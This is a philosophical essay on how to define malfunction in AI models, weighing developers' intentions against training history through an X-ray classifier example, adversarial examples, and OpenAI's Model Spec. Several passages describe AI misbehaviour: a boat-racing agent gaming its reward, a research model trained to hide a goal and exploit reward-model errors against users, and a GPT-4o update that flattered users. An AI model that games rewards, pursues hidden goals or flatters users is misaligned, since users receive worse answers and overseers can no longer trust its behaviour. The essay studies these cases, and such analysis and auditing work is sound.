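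| Working out and drafting every term costs too much | Engineering a fuller objective costs too much | Radiologists could outline the shadow on every scan, but the developer decides not to pay them |
| Nobody can describe or verify some conditions well enough to enforce them | Nobody knows how to train for some goals | The developer wants the network to judge scans as a radiologist would, but can only reward right labels |
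| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designers plan to revise the objective | The developer expects to retrain the network after hearing from hospitals |

They conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. But most of these are gaps in what the developer wrote down or trained for, and the intention behind them may still be clear. In their own AI example, OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to spin in circles around targets that gave points and never finished the race. The reward did not require finishing, but OpenAI plainly wanted the boat to race. The intention-based account gives the right answer here because it uses the developer's intention, not the reward, as the standard.

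The account has more trouble when the developer had no view at all. Suppose the X-ray developer thought of the network as both detecting the disease and finding the patients who need treatment, and never noticed that a patient could have the disease without needing treatment. Then a patient arrives with a case so mild that it will clear up by itself. The network should answer "ill" if its purpose is to detect the disease, but "healthy" if its purpose is to find patients who need treatment. The developer's past thoughts fit both answers, much as a person's past sums fit both of Kripke's rules.

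The best reply borrows from contract law. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress that people rarely rely on the words of a contract alone, because law and culture supply implied terms that fill the gaps. Medical practice could likewise fill gaps in what the developer of the X-ray reader intended. If radiologists normally report mild disease and leave treatment decisions to the patient's doctor, the network should output "ill", and the developer can be taken to have meant this all along.

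I think this reply mostly works, but at some cost.

The standard now comes partly from the medical profession instead of entirely from the developer. A defender of the account can say that the profession's customs are part of what developers of medical tools intend, because they take those customs for granted, as farmers and grocers do the customs of their trade. That is plausible for customs the developer knows about, but much less so for those it has never heard of.

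OpenAI fills some gaps differently, by asking the model to use judgment. Its October 2026 announcement calls for models that understand human intentions well enough to act sensibly in situations their instructions do not cover. The new Spec, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, warns against the opposite mistakes of following instructions only literally and privately deciding what someone "really" wants. For example, if a user asks for help with an angry email, the model may point out that the user could regret sending it, but should not treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision.

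An intention as broad as "use good judgment" covers most situations, but it makes malfunctions harder to identify. This is because someone must first decide what good judgment required, and two people at the same company may disagree about that.

### Many people's intentions

Many people help make a language model. Authors write the text it learns from, raters compare its outputs, policy writers decide how it should behave, and other companies adapt it for their own products. If they all count as designers, their intentions will conflict, and the same behavior will be a malfunction by one designer's intentions but not by another's.

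Most people who contribute to a model's training do not count as its designers. Someone who posted a recipe online in 2012 had no intentions about a language model, just as a miner has no intentions about the car that will contain the steel. Raters are more directly involved, but they usually judge outputs by the developer's guidelines. If they reward flattery when the guidelines require accuracy, the model may learn to flatter. The raters' preferences would explain this fault, but it counts as a fault because the model fails to do what the developer intended.

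The policy writers help set the standard. OpenAI reports that dozens of people have contributed text to the Spec, that any employee can propose changes, and that people from several parts of the company approve the final version. No single person needs to have the whole document in mind. A car company can intend its brakes to work in the rain even though no engineer understands the entire car, because the company has a procedure for deciding what its cars should do.

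For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with OpenAI's Model Spec, and OpenAI changed it in response to some of the disagreements. On the intention-based account, the respondents were advisers rather than designers, so their opinions affected what counted as a malfunction only if OpenAI adopted them.

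The intentions of companies that build products on a model are harder to dismiss as the standard, since those companies do decide what the model should do in their products. OpenAI ranks rules and instructions in an order it calls the chain of command. In the October 2025 *Model Spec*, rules that nobody can override come first, followed by OpenAI's other rules, instructions from the company building the product (which OpenAI calls the developer), the user's instructions, and finally defaults that context can override without an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz finds the order fundamentally unchanged in the 2026 version.

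In one of the test prompts that Guo and Wolfe describe, a company has set up a "HaikuBot" that must answer every message with a single haiku. A user who is writing a romantic poem asks for three to choose from. The right response is one haiku, because the company's instruction outranks the user's. That may annoy the user, but the model is working properly and would be malfunctioning if it gave all three.

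The account can treat the many intentions as parts of one larger intention. OpenAI intends the model to do what companies and users ask, within limits and in a certain order of priority. This works only if the developer has settled that order. Suppose half of the team building the X-ray reader wanted a screening tool that outputs "ill" in every doubtful case, and the other half wanted a tool for confirming a diagnosis. Nobody noticed the disagreement, so the team never decided which tool it was building. When the network outputs "ill" for a doubtful scan, it works as a screening tool but malfunctions as a confirming one.

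### Parts that nobody designed

An engineer who designs a car intends the alternator to charge the battery, so both the car and the alternator can malfunction. A network's developer has no such intention for a particular unit or connection. If a researcher found a unit in the X-ray reader that responds to the hospital's mark, the unit could not count as malfunctioning on this account, because nobody intended it to do anything in particular.

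Developers have some expectations about the inside of a network, since they choose an architecture to suit the patterns they think matter. Enni and Assent therefore describe models as indirectly designed. But these expectations can be wrong. Enni and Assent cite image networks that researchers assumed were recognising objects by building up increasingly complex shapes. Experiments showed that the networks relied heavily on texture instead.

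Whether those networks were malfunctioning depends on whether their developers intended them to use shape or merely expected it. One test is whether the developers would have counted the use of texture as a failure even if every answer had been right. Someone developing a network to sort holiday photographs probably would not, but the X-ray developer would, because a diagnosis based on the hospital's mark is worthless even when it happens to be right.

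The account also does not require a network's parts to have functions. A baker intends the dough to rise and has no intentions about any particular yeast cell, but the dough can still fail to rise. Likewise, a network can fail as a whole even if no part of it has failed at a job of its own. OpenAI similarly calls its Spec "an interface, not an implementation" because it describes the behaviour OpenAI wants without specifying how to produce it.

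The account gives no way to describe faults inside the network. A mechanic can say that a car won't start because its alternator has failed. A researcher studying the X-ray reader can identify which units cause the wrong diagnoses, but on this account she can't say that any of them is failing to do what it is for. Describing units as having functions requires another source for those functions, such as what training selected.

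### Intentions that change after release

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company began releasing GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026 and revised the Model Spec on 18 August. The revision added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Suppose the model's weights stayed the same and it gave the same vague answer about its limits in July and September. If the Spec in force at the time sets the standard, the model may have worked properly in July and malfunctioned in September without changing.

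This looks absurd, and the natural reply is that the standard is what the developer intended when it made and released the model. A car built in 1990 does not begin to malfunction when its maker decides that all new cars should have airbags. The reply also helps in interpreting the test scores. Guo and Wolfe note that the Spec has changed since OpenAI trained the older models, so some of the improvement in newer ones is to be expected. Where GPT-4o breaks a rule that OpenAI adopted only later, the model is out of date rather than malfunctioning.

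Fixing the date also stops developers from reclassifying a malfunction as correct behaviour by changing the standard afterwards. When training accidentally teaches behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI may change either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec means accepting the behaviour, which can be sensible if it turns out to be harmless or useful, but the model was still malfunctioning before the change.

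Some revisions only state more clearly what the developer intended all along, and these can properly apply to older models. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI says that the five values in the October 2026 version were already in the document. But a developer may be tempted to describe a new demand as an old one, or the reverse, and outsiders will often have only the published versions to judge by.

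Cars are also an imperfect comparison, because a car maker hands over the car, whereas OpenAI continues to run the model and can change its instructions or retrain it. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) argues that retraining is part of the nature of AI systems. On Ferrario's view, a system remains the same through retraining if it keeps the same technical function, is judged by the same criteria of trustworthiness, and meets them to a compatible degree. People who say that "ChatGPT" has improved over the years seem to assume something similar.

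The developer's intentions at release can reasonably set the standard for a fixed set of weights, while its current intentions set the standard for the service it keeps running. In September, GPT-5.6 Sol's vague answer would show no malfunction in the weights, but the service would fall short of what OpenAI then intended. OpenAI could fix that with new instructions, more training or a replacement model.

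### Models trained to misbehave

Sometimes a developer wants a model to behave badly. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden goal that users would not want, to test whether investigators could discover it. To instill this goal, the researchers taught the model about supposed errors in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's outputs during training as a stand-in for human judgment. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors, even where this made its answers worse for users. The model went on to exploit other errors that they had left out of this second stage.

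Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three found it, using methods that included searching the training data and examining patterns inside the network. The result is encouraging for people who hope to audit models before release, but it comes from one model with one planted goal, and the team that failed had no access to the weights or the training data.

When this model gives a user a worse answer to please an imaginary scorer, it does what its makers intended, so the intention-based account implies that it is not malfunctioning. The same account implies that it would be malfunctioning if it were an honest and helpful assistant, or if it described its hidden goal when asked.

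Medical schools use mannequins that simulate cardiac arrest, and a mannequin whose pulse stops during the simulation is working as intended. The researchers' model is likewise meant for auditors to practise on, so it has to behave like a faulty assistant. Its behaviour counts as "faulty" by the standard for ordinary assistants, whose makers intend them to help their users.

If "misaligned" means having goals that conflict with the developer's intentions, then the research model is not misaligned, since its developer wanted it to have this goal. Researchers who call such a model misaligned must be using another standard, such as users' interests or what developers intend for models they release to the public.

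Even a deliberately bad model can malfunction. If training had also given the model a second hidden goal that the researchers did not want, it would have failed by their own standard. But a developer's intentions can cover behaviour that nobody listed in advance. The model exploited some errors without direct training, and this was not a failure of the same kind, because the researchers were trying to give it a general goal rather than a fixed list of bad habits.

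Suppose someone copied the model and offered it to the public as an ordinary assistant. We could call this misuse, like using a network trained on chest images to read knee images, and say that the model itself is still sound. Or we could treat the person offering it as a second designer, whose intention the model fails to meet. Calling it misuse seems better if that person only relabeled a research model, while treating them as a second designer seems better if they adapted the model and believed it would help people.

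Kripke's point applies again if another company, while trying to build an ordinary assistant, accidentally produces a model with exactly the same weights as the research model. Both models would give users the same bad answers with the same probabilities and be equally dangerous in the same setting, but only the accidental model malfunctions. An auditor with only the weights might discover the hidden goal in both models, but would still have to ask the developers which one had gone wrong.

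## Selection during training as the standard

Developers cannot always say what they intended, but they often keep records of how they trained a network. If that history determines what the network is for, an auditor could in principle find the standard in the records without asking the developers. A unit that nobody designed could then have a function, just as biologists attribute functions to organs because of a history that nobody planned.

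### Functions from history

Larry Wright gave the idea its modern form in a 1973 article, *Functions*. He proposed that Z is the function of X when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. By this test, the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make noise. Philosophers call such theories etiological because they define a thing's function in terms of the causes of its existence.

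Wright's proposal counts too many effects as functions. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist whose gas hose springs a leak. The leak persists because the gas knocks him out before he can mend the hose, but nobody would call knocking him out the leak's function. Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) excludes the leak by requiring a history of copying. In her theory, a thing's proper function is roughly what its ancestors did that helps explain why they left copies, and the leak has no ancestors. Neander defended a similar theory in 1991 as an account of what biologists mean by "function", whereas Millikan was trying to describe what functions are, whatever anyone means by the word.

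Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, credits selected effects theories with distinguishing functions from lucky accidents, such as a nose's ability to hold up glasses, and with showing how a function can explain why a thing exists. They also allow for malfunction, because a thing's function depends on its history rather than its present abilities. A heart too weak to pump still has the function of pumping because it descends from hearts whose pumping kept their owners alive.

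### Davies's objection

In 2000 the philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies argued that etiological theories cannot allow for malfunction. Selection favoured hearts that could pump, so on his reading the theory defines the functional kind by the ability to pump. A heart that cannot pump therefore does not belong to the kind and has no function that it could fail to perform.

Defining the kind more broadly causes trouble too. Dark wings spread among peppered moths where soot had blackened the trees, because birds overlooked dark moths. If the kind is "dark wings", a pale wing falls outside it and so is not a defective member. Broadening the kind to "wings of any colour" includes pale wings, but it also gives them the function of hiding moths on sooty bark, although selection never favoured them for that.

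Part of the objection is easy to answer. A heart that pumped for sixty years and then failed had the defining property when it joined the kind, and the theory doesn't require it to keep that property. But this answer doesn't cover a heart that was defective from the start.

For those hearts, a defender can define the kind by descent and development instead of success. In Holt-Oram syndrome, a fault in a single gene, TBX5, often leaves a hole in the wall between the two sides of the heart. The process that built this heart is still mostly the one that built its ancestors, so it counts as a heart, though a defective one. A shapeless lump of tissue, left by development that went much further wrong, would not be a heart. Millikan accepted that the boundary is vague, but there are clear cases on either side.

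This reply works well enough for hearts, and copies of a network are an even easier case. A copy belongs to its kind because someone made it from the trained weights, even if the copying introduced an error. It is harder to say whether training can give the original network a function.

### What one update does

Most training uses some version of this rule:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

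The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Subtracting the gradient from the weights therefore moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the step.

A stripped-down version of the X-ray reader shows the rule at work. It has only two inputs, the shadow on the lung and the hospital's mark. The shadow counts as +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and the mark counts as +1 for hospital A and −1 for hospital B. The label is +1 for an ill patient and −1 for a healthy one. The network multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results:

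output = (weight on shadow × shadow) + (weight on mark × mark)

A positive output means "ill" and a negative one "healthy". The loss is the average of (label − output)² over the 1,000 training scans. Both weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1.

The shadow matches the label in 80% of scans, so the average of label × shadow is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The mark matches the label in 90%, so its average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. While both weights are 0, the gradient is −2 × 0.6 = −1.2 for the shadow and −2 × 0.8 = −1.6 for the mark. The first step therefore adds 0.12 to the shadow's weight and 0.16 to the mark's.

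After that the two inputs start to get in each other's way. They are independent among ill patients and among healthy ones, but they agree more often than not overall, because both tend to match the label. The average of shadow × mark is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The gradients become:

- for the shadow, −2 × (0.6 − weight on shadow − 0.48 × weight on mark)
- for the mark, −2 × (0.8 − weight on mark − 0.48 × weight on shadow)

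| | Weight on shadow | Weight on mark |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 step | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| After 2 steps | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| After 9 steps | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Best fit | 0.28 | 0.67 |

Training stops changing the weights when both gradients reach zero, at about 0.28 for the shadow and 0.67 for the mark. The shadow's weight first rises to 0.33 and then falls, because the network gradually comes to use the mark for part of what it had used the shadow for.

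The mark always has the larger weight, so the output is on the mark's side of zero at every stage. It is about 0.95 away from zero when the shadow agrees with the mark and about 0.4 away when they disagree. The shadow's weight never changes an answer, but it does lower the training loss from 0.36, the best that the mark could do alone, to 0.30.

Suppose a copying error shifts a decimal point, so that one copy has a weight of 0.067 on the mark and follows the shadow. If training gave the network the function of following the mark, this copy malfunctions, even though it would be right about 80% of the time at the new hospital, where sound copies are right half the time. Training history can therefore provide a standard that a copy may fail to meet, but that standard may have little to do with what doctors want.

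### Whether the weights compete

Calling training a form of selection may be only a metaphor, because the update rule changes the weights of one network, while natural selection works on many animals, some of which leave more offspring than others.

Garson's theory offers a way to test the comparison because it does not require offspring. On this theory, the function of a trait is the activity that helped it to multiply or persist, compared with its rivals, within a population. Garson designed the theory for things like synapses, the connections between nerve cells, which do not reproduce but last for different lengths of time. A newborn rat has several nerve cells connected to each muscle fibre, and two weeks later only one connection is left. On Garson's theory, the surviving synapse's function is whatever it did that allowed it to displace the others. He intends the theory for biology,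 so a failure to fit artifacts would not refute it, but it is the most promising version to try on a network.

Garson's definition includes the words "within a population" to rule out cases like rocks on a beach. Hard rocks outlast soft ones, but resisting erosion is not their function. Garson argues that the rocks are not a population because one rock's chances of lasting do not depend on the others. Critics replied that rocks tumbling down a mountain do smash one another. Garson has since added that members of a population must be of the same type and must affect one another's chances by using a common resource. Synapses can meet this condition when there is only one place for them to fill.

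Experiments on kittens in the 1960s provided an example of such competition. When researchers covered one eye from birth, most cells in the visual cortex came to respond only to the other eye, even after the cover came off. When they covered both eyes, the cells went on responding to both, although disuse alone should have done at least as much damage as covering one eye. The synapses serving the open eye had apparently displaced those serving the covered one.

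One can run a similar comparison on the X-ray reader. If the developer removes the marks from the training scans, the best weight on the shadow is 0.60. With the marks present, it is 0.28, although the shadow is equally reliable in both cases. So the shadow's weight is small because of the mark, much as the covered eye's synapses disappeared because of the open eye. The shared resource would be the error left to remove, since the shadow can't reduce error that the mark has already removed.

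The comparison with selection probably fails. Two heaters with thermostats in the same room also affect each other in this way, because the more warmth one provides, the less the other runs, but the room doesn't select between them. Similarly, both weights last through the whole of training, and neither displaces the other. A weight's old value doesn't compete with its new one either, since the rule calculates the new value directly instead of trying several and keeping the best.

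Garson himself makes a similar distinction about the brain. According to Hebb's rule, the connection between two neurons grows stronger when one frequently activates the other. Garson holds that this strengthening does not create new functions by itself, because nothing is competing.

Larger structures within a network are better candidates. Researchers use "circuit" to mean a group of units and connections that together carry out an identifiable task. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers on a clock-like scale that starts again from zero after 112. The network first memorised the answers in its training data. It then gradually developed a general method that also worked on new sums, and afterwards the memorised answers faded. The training penalised large weights, which in effect limited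 the total weight available to the two methods, and the general method produced the same answers with less.

That comes close to what Garson requires. The circuits competed to do the same job, they shared a resource, and one lasted because of what it did. But the network was tiny and had only one task, and the researchers had to work out its method in detail before they could say this. There is no comparable account of how most circuits in a large language model arose.

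### Choosing among answers and among networks

Training with rewards fits the theory better. Many etiological theorists already accept that trial and error creates functions. A rat tries several things in its cage, one of them produces food, and the rat then does it more often. In reinforcement learning, a language model produces several answers to a prompt, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The answers also compete, because their probabilities add up to 100%. If four answers each have a 25% chance and training raises one of them to 55%, the other three share the remaining 45%.

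Developers also select among whole networks. For example, the developer of ten X-ray readers discards the only one that uses the shadow, because it scores worse at hospitals A and B. The other nine score better there because they follow the mark. The ten networks compete for a single place, so this is selection by any reasonable definition.

But choosing among networks gives a function only to the traits that decided the choice. If all ten had followed the mark, the developer would have chosen among them on some other basis, and the choice would not have given following the mark a function. This is awkward because the most common faults in a batch of networks are the ones they all share.

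Millikan's theory offers a way around the problem of populations. She allows that a mechanism whose function is to suit its products to their circumstances can give those products derived functions. A chameleon's skin may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has been before, and that shade still has the function of matching the ground. Engineers have copied and reused training algorithms because these produce networks with low error, so one could say that each network's weights have the derived function of keeping error low on its data. This may well be right, but it shifts the relevant history from the training of one network to engineers' choices about which training algorithms to keep.

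Some philosophers' accounts require neither populations nor copying. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a view on which an outcome counts as successful if past outcomes of that kind helped create or strengthen the disposition that produced it. Gradient training clearly meets this condition. But without those requirements, the view needs another way to explain why a gas leak that prevents its own repair has no function.

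Training with rewards and choosing which network to release therefore both clearly involve selection in the strict sense. It is doubtful that ordinary training on labelled examples, which is how the X-ray reader got its weights, does too. Attributing a selected function to that network requires relying on either a derived function or the more permissive view of learning. Neither assumption is unreasonable, but attributing a selected function to the heart requires neither.

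### What the X-ray reader was selected to do

Even with that assumption, there is more than one way to describe what training selected. The network's tendency to follow the mark lasted because the mark matched the label, which recorded whether the patient was ill. Its function might therefore be to follow the mark, to keep the loss low, or to identify who is ill.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) takes the middle option for language models, saying that a set of weights gets its function from its role in minimising the loss. It also mentions a standard example from biology, the states in a toad's brain that help it catch flies. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether these states are for detecting flies or for detecting small dark moving things. The two went together while toads were evolving, so evolutionary history alone does not obviously settle the question.

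The choice among these functions matters little for the question of malfunction. If the network's function is to follow the mark, it performs perfectly at the new hospital. If its function is to keep the loss low on the training scans, it can still do that, since it would give the same answers to those scans today. If its function is to identify who is ill, it fails for half of the new patients. But a toad that snaps at a pellet rolling past also fails to catch a fly, though nothing is wrong with the toad. Both the toad and the network have met conditions unlike those in which their responses were useful, and the etiological standard does not count such a mismatch as a malfunction.

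### What a language model's training selected

Language models go through several stages of training, and each can favour something different. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, use this history to ask whether a model trained only on text can have internal states that are about the world. A state that represents something must be capable of misrepresenting it. Correlation alone does not make this possible, since smoke is a sign of fire but smoke without fire is not a mistake. A history of learning or selection can, because it gives a state something it is supposed to indicate. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models understand anything.

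In its first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. This gives it what Coelho Mollo and Millière call a proximate function, and the text alone sets the standard for performing it. Suppose a model continues "The Great Wall of China is visible from" with "the Moon" because people often write that. The continuation may be exactly right as a prediction even though the sentence is false. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also expresses doubt that this stage could produce functions that concern things outside the text.

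Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training can give a language model the further function of producing true statements, because the rewards depend partly on how the world is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model learns to predict the rankings of human raters, whose criteria usually include truthfulness. If they are right, the sentence about the Great Wall is a failure to perform that function.

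A function can change in this way. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) gives the example of Play-Doh, which its manufacturer first sold as a wallpaper cleaner. After children played with it, the manufacturer began to sell and improve it as a toy. Play-Doh is now a toy, so people who play with it are not misusing a wallpaper cleaner. The example is persuasive evidence that functions can change, but the manufacturer's intentions changed too, so it does not show that selection alone would have been enough to change the function.

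A more serious difficulty with truth as a selected function is that raters reward what they believe to be true. If most of them think that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, they reward the model for saying so. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a function does not require accuracy, since prey animals often react to predators that are not there. But a false alarm does not benefit the animal, and the reaction survives because a predator is sometimes there. A false answer that convinces the raters, however, gets the same reward as a true one. Truth therefore explains only the rewards given when the raters knew the facts, whereas their approval explains all of them. On a strict reading of the history, training selected for answers that raters approve of, which were often true.

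The stages can also conflict. Predicting text may favour repeating a popular myth, while later training may favour correcting it. A model that repeats the myth then does what the first stage selected for but not what the later stage selected for. Garson accepts conflicts like this in biology. The brain's reward system evolved to pursue things such as food and sex, but it can also learn to pursue cocaine, and he thinks that both may be functions. He considers this a useful result of his theory, but it is less useful for deciding whether a model is malfunctioning, unless there is a reason to give one stage priority. Etiological theorists often count only recent selection, so that a vestigial organ does not keep its ancient function. This would give priority to the last stage of training.

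Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt can give a model a temporary function. If the prompt lists several colour names with their numerical codes, the model can often work out the code for a colour not on the list. They treat this as a real form of learning, although the weights do not change. On Garson's theory, it is hard to see what a single conversation selects, since no change to the model outlasts it.

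### Patterns that people do not use

A person can see the hospital's mark, but training can also favour patterns that people would never notice. The best evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to tell, so that a network gets them wrong. For example, a network may label an altered photograph "dog" when it still looks like a cat to everyone.

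Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that such errors arise because the network responds to patterns that really do help to predict the right label. Many researchers had regarded the errors as glitches. The paper defines a feature's usefulness as the average of label × feature, with labels coded +1 and −1. By this measure the shadow in the X-ray example has a usefulness of 0.6 and the mark 0.8, the same numbers that determined the first step of training. A feature is robustly useful if it still predicts the label after an opponent has made the worst change the rules allow. If the rules let the opponent swap one hospital's mark for the other's, the mark always points to the wrong label and its usefulness drops to −1. If the opponent cannot alter the shadow, its usefulness stays at 0.6.

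Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It went as follows:

1. They trained a network on the photographs in the ordinary way.
2. For each training photograph they chose a class at random, and altered the photograph slightly until the network put it in that class.
3. They relabelled the photograph with the chosen class. A picture that looked like a cat might now carry the label "dog", so to a person most of the labels were wrong.
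4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, which suggests that the alterations contained useful information.

In a stricter version, they altered every photograph towards the next class on the list. Every picture of a cat then had the label "deer", so a network that relied on what cats look like would learn to call them deer and do worse than chance on the test. They repeated both versions with nine broad classes from ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

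| Training data | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The stricter version is more convincing because anything visible in those pictures pointed to the wrong answer. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the class. Ordinary training had made the first network sensitive to these patterns because they reduced its errors. When such a network classifies an altered picture of a cat as a dog, it is doing what its training favoured. That is not a malfunction by the etiological standard, though it plainly is one to a developer who wanted a network that classifies pictures by what people can see.

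Later work has narrowed the title's claim. In *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled a network, but new networks trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs. So at least some of these errors come from sensitivities that did not help in training. Those sensitivities are accidents of how the network turned out, more like the nose's ability to hold up glasses, so selection gives no reason to call the resulting errors correct.

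People may also be sensitive to the patterns. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people pairs of slightly altered photographs and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the one altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when neither picture looked anything like a cat. The effect was far weaker in people than in networks.

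### Lens flares

A pattern can help to predict a label without being a feature of the thing in the photograph. Cameron Buckner, in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), compares the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found to lens flares. The bright discs in a photograph taken towards the sun come from light scattering inside the lens, not from objects in the scene, but someone who knows how lenses work can use them to tell where the sun was. The patterns that networks use may similarly result from the way a particular kind of network processes images. Buckner thinks researchers need to find out which of them are artefacts, and whether those are worth using or removing.

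Later evidence somewhat favours the comparison. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether the same patterns were useful to networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of an image. The patterns were much less useful to these networks than to networks trained with labels, whereas features that people can see were useful to both. That is roughly what one would expect of a flare, which depends on the type of lens. It doesn't prove that the patterns are artefacts, since a real feature may also be useful for one task and not for another.

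Under the etiological standard, a response that lasted through training because it reduced errors has the same claim to be a function whether it detects a property of cats or a by-product of the network's own processing. This is a weakness if the standard is supposed to tell a good network from a bad one. A radiologist, for example, would want to know whether the network was detecting something in the patient.

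A pattern that nobody recognises is also not necessarily spurious. The title of Boge (2024), *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Researchers use the horse's name for networks that rely on subtle clues that fail outside their own data. Boge worries about the opposite case, in which a network succeeds because it has found a feature that holds up well on new data but for which people have no concept. He mentions AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 competition, about two thirds of its predictions were as accurate as laboratory measurements, but understanding did not improve as much as prediction did.

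A network that detects disease in chest scans might likewise respond to a lung texture that no radiologist has described. Its developer would find the texture as hard to interpret as an adversarial pattern. To learn whether it is a real sign of the disease, testing the network at hospitals that supplied none of its training scans would be more useful than examining the texture, because a real sign should still predict the disease there.

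## Misaligned models that do what training selected

Someone who accepts training history as the standard has a short argument that misaligned networks do not malfunction, however badly they behave:

1. A thing malfunctions only if it fails to perform its function.
2. A network's function is whatever training selected it to do.
3. A misaligned network does what training selected it to do.
4. Therefore a misaligned network does not malfunction.

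The first premise needs correcting because a thing can perform its function and still misfunction by causing avoidable harm. The argument therefore shows at most that misaligned networks do not dysfunction. The second premise requires that training can give a network functions. That is doubtful for some kinds of training, but worth assuming here to see where the argument leads.

To support the conclusion, the third premise has to mean that the network is doing what training selected when it misbehaves. If it means only that the network still does most of what training selected, it is true of nearly every misaligned network, but it does not rule out a defect. A heart with a leaking valve is defective even though it also does most of what selection favoured.

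Whether a misaligned model is doing what training selected depends largely on how its misbehaviour scores on the training objective. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) uses this score to separate two kinds of failure. Unwanted behaviour earns a high reward when the developer has misspecified the goal, and a low reward when the network has misgeneralised, because the network is then pursuing something other than what the reward measures. Some misbehaviour fits neither description, because it appears in situations that training never scored.

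### A model that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model widely used in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or overly agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

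OpenAI trains such models partly by rewarding good answers, which it identifies by combining signals such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and so probably made the problem worse. This assessment was early and the update changed several things at once, so the ratings are a likely contributor but not proven to be the only cause.

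A new training signal can change which answer training favors, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a user describes a reckless plan, and the model produces one frank answer and one flattering one.

| | Score on main signal | Score from users | Total if main signal counts for 90% | Total if main signal counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
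| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

The flattering answer scores higher overall once the main signal counts for less than 62.5% of the total. Training then makes flattery more likely, although nobody has decided to reward it and the main signal still scores the frank answer higher.

If something like this happened, the third premise is true of the updated model. Flattery earned a high reward, so training made it more common, and the released model flattered people as a result, although nothing in it had broken.

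The second premise is harder to accept. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, so by the developer's intentions the model was malfunctioning from the day of its release. A defender of the premise can reply that OpenAI got what it trained for and should blame the training. That is a fair account of the cause, but it doesn't show that the rewards determined what the model was for. OpenAI chose the rewards to try to get the behavior it wanted, and changed them when they failed. In its first statement, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A rating given straight after an answer shows whether the user liked it, but the user may not find out until much later whether the advice was good.

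The premise also leaves out the selection that happened outside training. Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new model. They seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good too. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to launch because of the users' response. It withdrew the model a few days later. So both the training and the decision to launch favoured the agreeable version, while the withdrawal favoured its more balanced predecessor. If functions come from selection, it is unclear why training should count and the withdrawal should not. Someone looking at the whole series of versions might conclude that the model's function was to give balanced answers, because OpenAI kept the version that gave them.

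### Training on the right costs

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found that trying to fix a misspecified goal by putting what people want into the training objective can produce worse results, even when the developer knows exactly what that is.

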